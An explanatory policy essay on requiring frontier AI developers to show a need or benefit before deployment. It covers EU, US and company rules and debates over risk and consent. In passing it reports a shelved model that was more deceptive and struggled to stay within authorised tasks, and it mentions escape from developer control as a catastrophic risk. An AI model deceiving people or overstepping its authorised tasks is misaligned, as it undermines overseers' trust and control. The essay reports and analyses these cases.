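# Needs-based justification requirements for deploying frontier AI

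## What is a needs-based justification requirement?

A needs-based justification requirement bars a technology from use until its proposer shows a social benefit or need that warrants its risks. The United Kingdom, for example, bans any new type of activity involving ionising radiation until ministers find that its benefits outweigh the harm to health. Norway once kept new medicines off its market if existing ones already met the medical need. In artificial intelligence, the requirement would apply to the companies that build the most capable models. Before releasing a model, a company would have to show what society stands to gain from it, as well as showing that it is safe enough.

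### Frontier models and their deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People can use a general-purpose model for a very wide range of tasks, from writing software to designing proteins, most of which its developer did not choose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable one that might have abilities threatening severe harm to public safety. Later definitions tend to consider only how capable a model is compared with others. For example, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a US advocacy group, defines a frontier model as one that equals or surpasses the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold rises as models improve.

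Deployment means making a model available for use. A developer can release a model to the public through a chatbot, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or as a file that anyone can download. It can also restrict access to users it has approved. In June 2026 the US developer Anthropic did both with one underlying model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that redirect most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity filters, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this split in the next version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In a staged release, the developer opens a model to successively larger groups of users and makes a new decision at each step.

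Deployment includes use inside the developer's own company, though outsiders see little of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using highly capable models for AI research under limited external oversight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most advanced systems are often used internally first. A rule that covered only public release would therefore often apply only after a system was already in use.

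By default, the developer decides whether to deploy a model. In the United States, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The order states explicitly that it does not create a mandatory licence. An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one without authority from an existing or new statute.

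In practice, a developer's decision to deploy is not always final. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers, though it later restored them. Two weeks afterwards OpenAI, at the government's request, opened its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and the broad launch waited for official clearance in July. The Center for American Progress, a critic of these interventions, calls them licensing in all but name. The government's criteria are hard to check because the White House completed its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October. The public record shows that officials intervened over security,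 but gives no sign that they asked whether anybody needed the models.

### Three tests

Under a safety test, the decision-maker asks only whether the risks are acceptable. In the usual cycle, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the developer estimates the risk, compares it with a limit fixed beforehand, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and repeats until the product is fit for release. Some older industries state the limit as a number. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. The basic test does not consider whether the product is useful, so a harmless product with no use would pass.

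It would fail a benefit test, under which the decision-maker asks whether the total benefits outweigh the risks. Britain's radiation rules use this kind of test. The UK government's *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), the official guidance to those rules, defines a type of activity as justified when its benefit to individuals or society exceeds the damage to health it may cause. After approval, operators must still satisfy separate rules, such as dose limits, before they can start work. A product with enormous benefits and serious dangers could pass the benefit test and still exceed a safety limit, so a regulator who wants both protections has to apply both tests.

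Under a need test, the decision-maker asks whether the product meets a need that existing or less risky alternatives do not meet. The UK government does not require applicants to compare their activity with others that deliver similar benefits, although anyone may request a review of an approved activity when important evidence emerges about another technique with the same purpose. Considering alternatives makes the test stricter and also different in kind, because the result depends on what else is on the market. An unchanged product could pass and then fail a few months later because a competitor had released something similar.

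### An invented example

Suppose a company builds a coding model that completes 82 of 100 standard programming jobs, while the best models already on the market complete 80. The new model is also slightly better at finding weaknesses in other people's software, which gives criminals a little extra help with cyberattacks.

Suppose also that we can put yearly dollar values on these effects. Users would gain $1,000 million from the new model, or $980 million from its rivals if it were never released. Criminals would do $400 million of damage with the new model, or $370 million with its rivals. The release therefore adds $20 million of benefit and $30 million of harm. The regulator's safety limit is $50 million of added harm.

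| Test | What the regulator compares | Millions of dollars a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | Added harm with the limit | 30 against 50 | Pass |
| Benefit test | Total benefit with total harm | 1,000 against 400 | Pass |
| Need test | Added benefit with added harm | 20 against 30 | Fail |

The model fails the need test because existing models already supply 98 percent of its benefit. If the added harm had been only $5 million, the result would depend on how strictly the law defined need. A lenient regulator would accept any net gain over the alternatives, while a strict one might still refuse, reasoning that a slight improvement doesn't meet a need when programmers can already get 80 out of 100 jobs done.

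AI developers already compare models with alternatives when they discuss risk. Many measure what Ziosi and colleagues call marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the software flaws the model had found in a demonstration were simple and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Under a need test, this argument would both help and hurt the developer, because a new model that does what rival models can already do adds little danger but also little benefit. However, Anthropic was defending one narrow capability, and it claimed at launch that Fable 5 surpassed all its earlier public models in general. The result of a need test would have depended on those wider gains.

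### Five choices in designing the rule

Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide who bears the burden of proof, how strong the evidence must be, which existing product or alternative the regulator measures added value against (the comparator), what the regulator judges, and who makes the decision. The same coding model can be approved under one set of choices and rejected under another.

The burden of proof matters most when the size of the benefits and harms is unknown. The model then stays off the market if the developer bears the burden, but can be released if the regulator does. In Britain the applicant bears it and must submit an appraisal of economic, social, environmental and safety effects. If the information is insufficient, officials will first ask for more. An AI developer would present the equivalent material in a benefit case, which is the documented argument and evidence submitted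 to pass a benefit test or a need test.

It is harder to say how much evidence should be enough. A regulator could accept a plausible argument or insist on measured results from real users. More data would not settle every case, because benefits and harms are often measured in different units. The UK government concedes that its own weighing of the two will be subjective in most cases, and that methods for converting radiation doses into money exist but are not universally accepted. The damage from cyberattacks and the value of programmers' time can at least both be expressed in money. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to frontier AI, where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure.

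The choice of comparator alone can decide a case. Suppose the company's previous coding model gave users $700 million of benefit and enabled $360 million of damage. Compared with that model instead of the best rivals, the new one adds $300 million of benefit and $40 million of harm, and passes easily. Developers already use different baselines for risk. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own last model and competitors' models. They also warn that when the baseline keeps moving, each increase in risk can look small while the total climbs.

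A need test might make releases rarer and each one a bigger leap, because a company refused permission for a 2 percent improvement would probably keep working and return with a 10 percent improvement. That would work against a safety standard suggested by Anderljung and colleagues, to avoid large jumps in capability between generations of models.

The requirement must also specify whether the regulator judges a model, a level of access or a use. Ball and a co-author (2025) describe a long-running split between people who want to regulate AI models and people who want to regulate what others do with them. Britain's radiation rules apply to whole classes of activity because the uses within a class are assumed to have broadly similar benefits and harms. Where they do not, as with nuclear power stations of very different designs, ministers may have to judge each design separately. The uses of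 a general-purpose model have much less in common. Judging each use separately is also difficult because, as Anthropic notes, a query that helps a security professional may be dangerous coming from an attacker. Judging the level of access is a possible compromise. If the company in the example offered its model only to vetted defenders, the added harm might fall from $30 million to $1 million while the added benefit fell only from $20 million to $15 million, so the restricted version would pass even though the public one failed.

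The decision on whether deployment is justified could be made by the developer, a technical agency, ministers, a court, the legislature or another body. Engineers can do much of the work in a safety test, but weighing programmers' convenience against attacks on hospitals is closer to politics, which is a reason to give the decision to people whom voters can remove. Elected politicians have interests of their own, though, and the Center for American Progress warns that a president with unchecked control over releases could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. Britain gives the decision to ministers but excludes any minister involved in promoting the activity in question.

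### Need, demand and the power to refuse

Need differs from market demand. The invented coding model might sell very well, since a programmer choosing between two products at the same price will take the better one, even if it is only slightly better. Those sales would show that customers prefer the model, but not that they lacked an adequate one before, and they would not account for the victims of cyberattacks, who have no part in the purchase. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that figure was likewise evidence of demand. Need can also exist where demand is weak. The White House order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence, and such institutions may need more protection than they can afford. Still, demand is some evidence of benefit, and a regulator who ignored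 it entirely would have to explain why so many people were paying for something they could do without.

A duty to publish a benefit case also differs from a power to refuse release. Under a duty to publish, a company must state what its model is for and whom it will help. Journalists, customers and competitors can attack the statement, but the company may release the model regardless. Under a power to refuse, a regulator can block the release if the case is inadequate. Britain's radiation rules combine the two. Officials publish applications and decisions in a register, and a person who ignores an order to stop an unjustified activity can face a fine or prison.

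Some proposals fall in between. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model under that framework, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A need test with the same kind of deadline would let developers go ahead whenever the regulator fell behind, even if the law allowed the regulator to refuse deployment.

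## Do current AI rules and company policies ask for a benefit case?

Current AI rules and company policies mostly do not require a benefit case for whole models. Under the European Union's code for the most capable models, the test is whether the risks are acceptable. The main bills before the US Congress would let the government stop a model for being dangerous but not for being useless. Benefits have a formal role in two places. Anthropic has promised to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a House bill of July 2026 would require licensed inspectors to make a similar comparison. Rules for particular uses of AI, such as live facial recognition by the police, more often require proof of necessity or a statement of the expected benefit.

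### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale danger from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show how they meet the duties by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

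Commitment 4 of the Code governs decisions to develop, release or use a model. For each systemic risk, the developer normally defines tiers, or measurable levels of capability. A tier for biological weapons might begin where a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get round the safeguards. It may proceed only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

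Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed, including any outside advice. A signatory could do all of this without mentioning the model's benefits. It must also describe how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. That information would help in a benefit case, but the measures on accepting risk don't require anyone to weigh it.

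The provisions on accepting risk and on reasons for proceeding neither mention benefits nor rule them out. Developers write their own criteria, and the tiers may include "other suitable metrics" alongside capabilities. A company might therefore argue that a somewhat higher biological risk is acceptable in a model that speeds up vaccine research. The argument would be weak, because signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and speeding up vaccine research does not make the model less useful to a terrorist.

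Benefits have a clearer role in the choice of safeguards. The Code's opening principles encourage developers to find methods that reduce biological risk without needlessly weakening a model's biomedical abilities. A developer choosing between two equally protective filters would therefore have a reason to pick the one that blocks fewer legitimate researchers.

The Code also uses comparators, but only to judge risk. A developer can skip the Code's security commitment for a model if anyone can already download the parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a more capable one. Guarding the weaker model would achieve little, because thieves could get the stronger one for free.

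### Company policies

Anthropic has come closest to adopting a benefit test. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes how the company aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The previous policy was closer to a safety test, because it committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, as version 3.0, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The changelog for the four later versions, up to version 3.4 of July 2026, records no change to the role of benefits.

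Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. Most of the required contents concern threats, test results and safeguards, but the report must also include a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether, and if so why, it believes that corresponding benefits justify the risks. The policy sets no method for estimating the benefits and no minimum standard of evidence for them.

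Anthropic must give a fuller analysis of benefits only if it concludes that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly on the ground that its marginal risk is low compared with competitors' systems. It must then set out the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier. These may include its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Such benefits come from Anthropic's position in the industry rather than from customers' use of the model, and other developers could make the same claim about themselves.

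The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the report. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors, must also approve it. Outside reviewers examine some reports, mainly for the quality of the risk analysis. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis, but the policy only requires that analysis to cover risks. Anthropic can therefore release a model before explaining why the model's benefits justify its risks.

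The policy also differs from a need test in how it treats a company with no close rivals. Suppose Anthropic had clear evidence that it alone would soon have a model able to automate AI research. Under a need test, the case for releasing that model would be unusually strong, since no existing product could do its job. Anthropic's policy instead calls for delay until the company either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. With no competitor close behind, waiting would not put a less careful developer in the lead.

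OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) is closer to a pure safety test. It sets capability thresholds in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has a similar structure. Before externally releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are under control. Both companies cite the benefits of AI when they explain why they build it, but neither framework requires a developer to demonstrate those benefits before release.

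OpenAI's most prominent recent refusal fits this pattern. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed an account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Neither problem concerns how useful the model would have been. A need test would have added a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI already offered. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

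### The American bills of 2026

The first of the year's main House proposals was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It combined transparency rules for frontier developers with independent verification and whistleblower protection. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed within the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

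The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a benefit test. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

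This test could be very lenient. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion a year to its users and might cause one disaster costing $200 billion. If an inspector multiplies probability by magnitude, the benefits outweigh the risk until the yearly chance of disaster reaches one in four, a level few people would call safe. If only added benefit counts, and harmless rivals would supply $49 billion of the $50 billion anyway, the new model adds $1 billion and the highest permissible chance falls to one in 200. The bill's definition does not mention alternatives. It also includes all of a model's anticipated benefits but only its catastrophic risks, so a million small frauds, each a separate incident, would not count against the model.

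The inspectors would be private bodies called independent verification organisations, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. Applicants for a licence would propose their own metrics and methods, including a procedure for ordering corrective action when a developer falls short. The first working method for weighing a frontier model's benefits might therefore come from a private firm's licence application.

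The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary could not use this power against a model that had few benefits but posed no imminent catastrophic risk.

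Two stronger bills had joined the FRONTIER Act by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a common design with a new regulator in the Commerce Department, evaluations of advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Its sponsors' outline also includes emergency authority (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before release. A benefit case would fit naturally into licensing, because developers already have to apply and submit evidence, but the system's purpose is to catch dangerous models.

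A separate group of senators spent September negotiating a duty of care, which would legally require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) first reported the talks. The commerce secretary might also be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Companies could have challenged a blocked release in federal court, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should hold (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce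 a bill before the November election.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web described the bill's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Ground for stopping a model | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows it pending in committee; Trahan has since issued a revision without Obernolte's formal backing |
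| SAFE AI Act | Unacceptable danger; in an emergency, serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | No approval from the regulator, which looks for dangerous models | Introduced by Schiff |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Officials judge the model unsafe | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's bill | Imminent catastrophic risk, which the government must prove in court | Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws |

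Every ground in the table concerns danger. Benefits might still count indirectly, through words such as "reasonable" and "unacceptable". American courts have often judged whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its burden with the harm it would prevent, and a developer could argue that the burden of withholding a model includes everything its users would lose. Benefits would then be an optional defence. A company with no benefits to show could leave the argument out, whereas it would fail a needs-based justification requirement.

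### Rules for particular uses

Anthropic's plans show that a developer can treat a particular use of a model very differently from the model itself. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) keeps a non-binding plan from October 2024 to let selected partners use its models with adjusted safeguards. It intended to vet each partner for trustworthiness and for "the beneficial nature of their use-case". A laboratory that wanted a biology filter relaxed would thus have to explain the benefit of its intended use, while members of the public using the model with its standard safeguards would not.

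EU data protection law has a similar step. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (2016) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment must cover "the necessity and proportionality of the processing operations" in relation to their purposes, the risks, and the planned safeguards. The organisation chooses the purpose, so a hospital that wants an AI system to predict missed appointments must explain why the system needs patients' addresses, but it does not have to prove that society needs fewer missed appointments. If the assessment shows that the risk would remain high without further measures, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

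Legislators themselves chose the permissible purposes for live facial recognition. Article 5 of the AI Act (2024) bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places unless it is "strictly necessary" for a listed objective. The objectives are searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in specified serious crimes. Police must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they did not use the system, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone involved. A judge or an independent authority must then authorise each use and confirm that its duration, location and targets are limited to what is necessary. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours.

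This comes close to a need test with a power to refuse. Suppose police want to scan every face in a railway station for a week to find an abducted child. If the kidnapper's train leaves tonight, a judge might allow one evening and refuse the other six days. If officers already know which carriage the child is in, they may not need the scan. The judge can assess the need because the request names a purpose, a place and a period.

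Under memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, US federal agencies must complete an impact assessment before using high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment must state the system's intended purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. An agency that wants AI to sort disability claims could, for example, estimate how many weeks applicants would save. An agency that cannot meet the memo's minimum practices and has no waiver must stop using the system. The company that built the underlying model has no corresponding duty to show that the model benefits society.

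The French standards body AFNOR included a need test in its 2024 specification on frugal AI, SPEC 2314. To describe a service as frugal, its provider must demonstrate that the service needs AI and that a method using fewer resources couldn't meet the same objective. The people involved must also have questioned the underlying need and adopted practices that reduce the environmental impact. For example, a town planning a chatbot to tell residents when the library opens would have to explain why a web page wouldn't be enough. The specification is voluntary, so a town that fails the test can still launch the chatbot but can't call it frugal under the specification.

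### Why tests for uses can ask more

A necessity test requires deployers to say what they need the AI system for. The police, the hospital and the town can each do this, and can then compare the system with an alternative, such as ordinary police work or a web page. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to do it for thousands of purposes, each with different alternatives. The developer can at least test for some dangers directly before release, for example by checking whether the model helps with a pathogen or deceives its overseers. This helps to explain why rule-makers have concentrated on safety when they judge whole models.

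The FRONTIER Act shows that legislators can write a benefit test for a whole model. They left the hardest part, the method, to inspectors, and they gave the government no power to stop a model merely because its benefits were too small.

Tests for individual uses cannot fully replace a test for the model either. Each hospital and police force can justify its own system without anyone deciding whether the underlying model should be publicly available. If criminals steal that model or bypass its safeguards, they will use it without an impact assessment. The harm they cause is not part of any approved use, so only someone judging the model as a whole would have reason to count it.

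## Why make developers show a need, and why not?

The argument for making developers show a need has four premises. Releasing a frontier model imposes risks on people who did not agree to them. Whoever imposes such risks owes those people a reason. Sales are not an adequate reason, because buyers do not bear the harm to others. Where similar models exist, only the new model's added benefit counts. Supporters of free innovation dispute these premises. Some people who fear AI catastrophes have the opposite worry, that a company could use the promise of curing cancer to excuse endangering everyone.

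### The proposals

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes making high-risk AI unlawful until its provider justifies it. The paper's definition of high risk follows the draft of the EU's AI Act and includes systems for hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure. The provider would have to convince a public authority that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The public would see at least a summary of the justification and could use it to contest the system's decisions. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022), an earlier version of the proposal, would have developers assess their own systems first and apply for approval only if the risk turns out to be high.

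Most of these conditions concern how well a system works, but judging its purpose involves asking whether anybody needs it. For example, researchers found that people who searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have a distinctive tremor in their mouse movements. Malgieri and Pasquale would license health care providers to use this pattern for early diagnosis, but not a company with no reasonable way of improving the person's health. They would also consider licensing facial recognition to find terrorists, but not to ticket speeding drivers.

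*AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter to congressional leaders from the Future of Life Institute and the youth movement Encode Justice, applies directly to general-purpose AI. It supports a federal licensing system in which the regulator would refuse deployment of an advanced AI system unless the developer could demonstrate that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that "its potential benefits outweigh its risks". This adds a benefit test to a safety test, but it is not a need test because the letter does not mention alternatives. One recipient was Jay Obernolte, who three years later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has its own comparison of benefits and catastrophic risk.

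The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) also puts the burden of proof on developers in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, but he wants them to pass a safety test by showing before deployment that the risk is small.

### Risk without consent

Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and asks the passengers whether to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. If a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, releasing it would cause 8,000 deaths on average, and unlike the passengers, hardly any of the people at risk would have had a say.

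An obvious objection is that nearly every technology endangers people who never agreed to it. Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would stop any project that affects many people. He instead proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. No existing institution could hold such a vote. A public justification, judged by officials who answer to voters, is a weaker but more practical substitute.

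Companies might reply that the public has already consented by using their products. That is hard to reconcile with recent US surveys in which a majority of voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. But a regulator can learn little from general opinions about AI when deciding whether to approve a particular model, and many of the same voters may use AI every day.

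The premise also depends on the size of the risk. Häggström would not object to a chance of catastrophe as small as the one he takes when crossing a street. If a model adds almost no danger for bystanders, its developer owes them almost no explanation. The argument therefore supports a needs-based justification requirement only for models that remain risky even with safeguards.

### Who should have to prove what?

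Permissionless innovation lets people introduce a technology until someone shows that it is harmful. Its supporters point out that nobody knows all the uses of a new product in advance, and that a regulator who refuses a product may never find out what the public lost. The White House has similarly warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the country's position against China, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

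Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defend precaution instead. They recommend a maximin strategy, in which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. If the worst result of releasing a model is human extinction and the worst result of delaying it is ten years of lost medical progress, the regulator delays, even if the release would probably have gone well. They add that future generations could still decide to speed up AI development, but nobody could reverse an extinction.

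The result depends on which disasters the regulator considers. Delay could also end in extinction if a pandemic arrived that only advanced AI could stop. Arbel and colleagues would relax the rules in such an emergency. Critics could answer that by then it would be too late to develop the needed system, but Arbel and colleagues do not think being marginally better prepared justifies having no regulation at all.

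Even if the argument for precaution is right, it mainly supports a safety test rather than a needs test. A maximin regulator, who chooses the option with the least bad worst case, would have no reason to refuse a harmless but useless model.

Another way to make developers answer for the risks they impose is liability, which would let them release what they liked but make them pay for any harm. Officials would not have to predict anything, and companies would have a financial reason to test their models. Arbel and colleagues value lawsuits for these incentives and as an early warning of dangerous products, but do not think they are enough. Victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular developer, and courts are slow. Malgieri and Pasquale add that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business.

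Large penalties have a different problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It would gain on average from any release that earned more than $500 million. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* recommends criminal as well as civil penalties for serious violations. Prison might deter executives whom bankruptcy would not, but it could not undo any deaths the disaster caused.

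Withdrawing a product after release can hurt people. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika and against ChatGPT, which distressed many users. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they use the episode to argue for approval before people come to depend on a system. Liability works best for harms that victims can trace and companies can afford to compensate, such as a chatbot's bad financial advice, and worst for catastrophes, where the case for prior approval is strongest.

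### Who decides what people need?

A customer's willingness to buy a product does not necessarily justify it to the people it endangers. Malgieri and Pasquale give the example of a driver who might happily buy a self-driving car that would swerve into a crowd to save its owner.

Defenders of the market can accept this and still argue that demand is the best evidence of need. Buyers know more about their own lives than officials do, and they have to back their stated preferences with money. An official who ranks a chemist's use of a model above a novelist's is also judging how people should live, which many citizens would not want the government to do.

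A benefit test can avoid most of this ranking. The regulator could accept the value users place on a model and subtract the harm to everyone else. If companies had to compensate all their victims in full and raised their prices to cover the cost, sales alone might show that a product's benefits exceeded its harms, because customers would be buying it at a price that included those harms. The premise that sales do not justify risk is therefore most convincing for catastrophes that liability cannot cover.

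A strict need test is harder to defend against this objection because it requires deciding which wants count. Voters are entitled to rank the purposes of a public agency, as Malgieri and Pasquale do when they put catching terrorists above ticketing drivers. The same argument does much less to justify officials telling a private citizen that a slightly better writing assistant is unnecessary.

### Counting only what is new

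The fourth premise prevents a developer from taking credit for benefits that people would have had anyway. Its weakness is that useful progress often comes in small steps, which a strict regulator might reject one by one. If the regulator rejected every model that was only 2 percent better than the last, it would block a series of improvements that could double performance after 35 models.

Small risks accumulate too. Häggström warns that a company willing to accept a 2 percent chance of human extinction from one model would presumably accept it for the next, and that other companies would do the same. After 35 releases at 2 percent each, humanity's chance of having survived would be about 49 percent. A regulator who looks at one release at a time can therefore underestimate both the progress and the danger. To avoid this, the regulator would have to keep a running total of each.

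### Can a promised cure excuse a catastrophe?

The FRONTIER Act shows how a benefit test can weaken protection. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives weighs catastrophic risk against anticipated benefits, so a company that can plausibly promise more good has to do less about the danger. Two equally dangerous models would need different safeguards if one might cure Alzheimer's disease and the other only made video games.

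Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in July 2026 that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to AI companies, which have a strong incentive to release risky systems. The bill gives the independent inspectors a reason to be strict. They could lose their licences if models they had verified fell short of the standard, unless they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But they would apply the same standard, under which a large enough anticipated benefit could justify a grave risk.

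The potential benefits of advanced AI are so large that they could justify almost anything. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately increases life expectancy compared with never launching as long as

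(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would still be 33 percent.

Bostrom does not recommend a launch at those odds. In his fuller models, safety improves over time, and the best strategy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he cautioned that a final judgement would have to consider other important factors. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Still, the calculation shows what a regulator might have to approve if the law required only that benefits outweigh risks.

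A developer could promise far less than 1,400 years and still justify some risk of human extinction to a regulator that simply counted lives. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a company persuaded the regulator that its model would end all these deaths one year sooner, the 62 million lives saved would outweigh any risk below about 0.8 percent, or one in 129, of killing all eight billion people.

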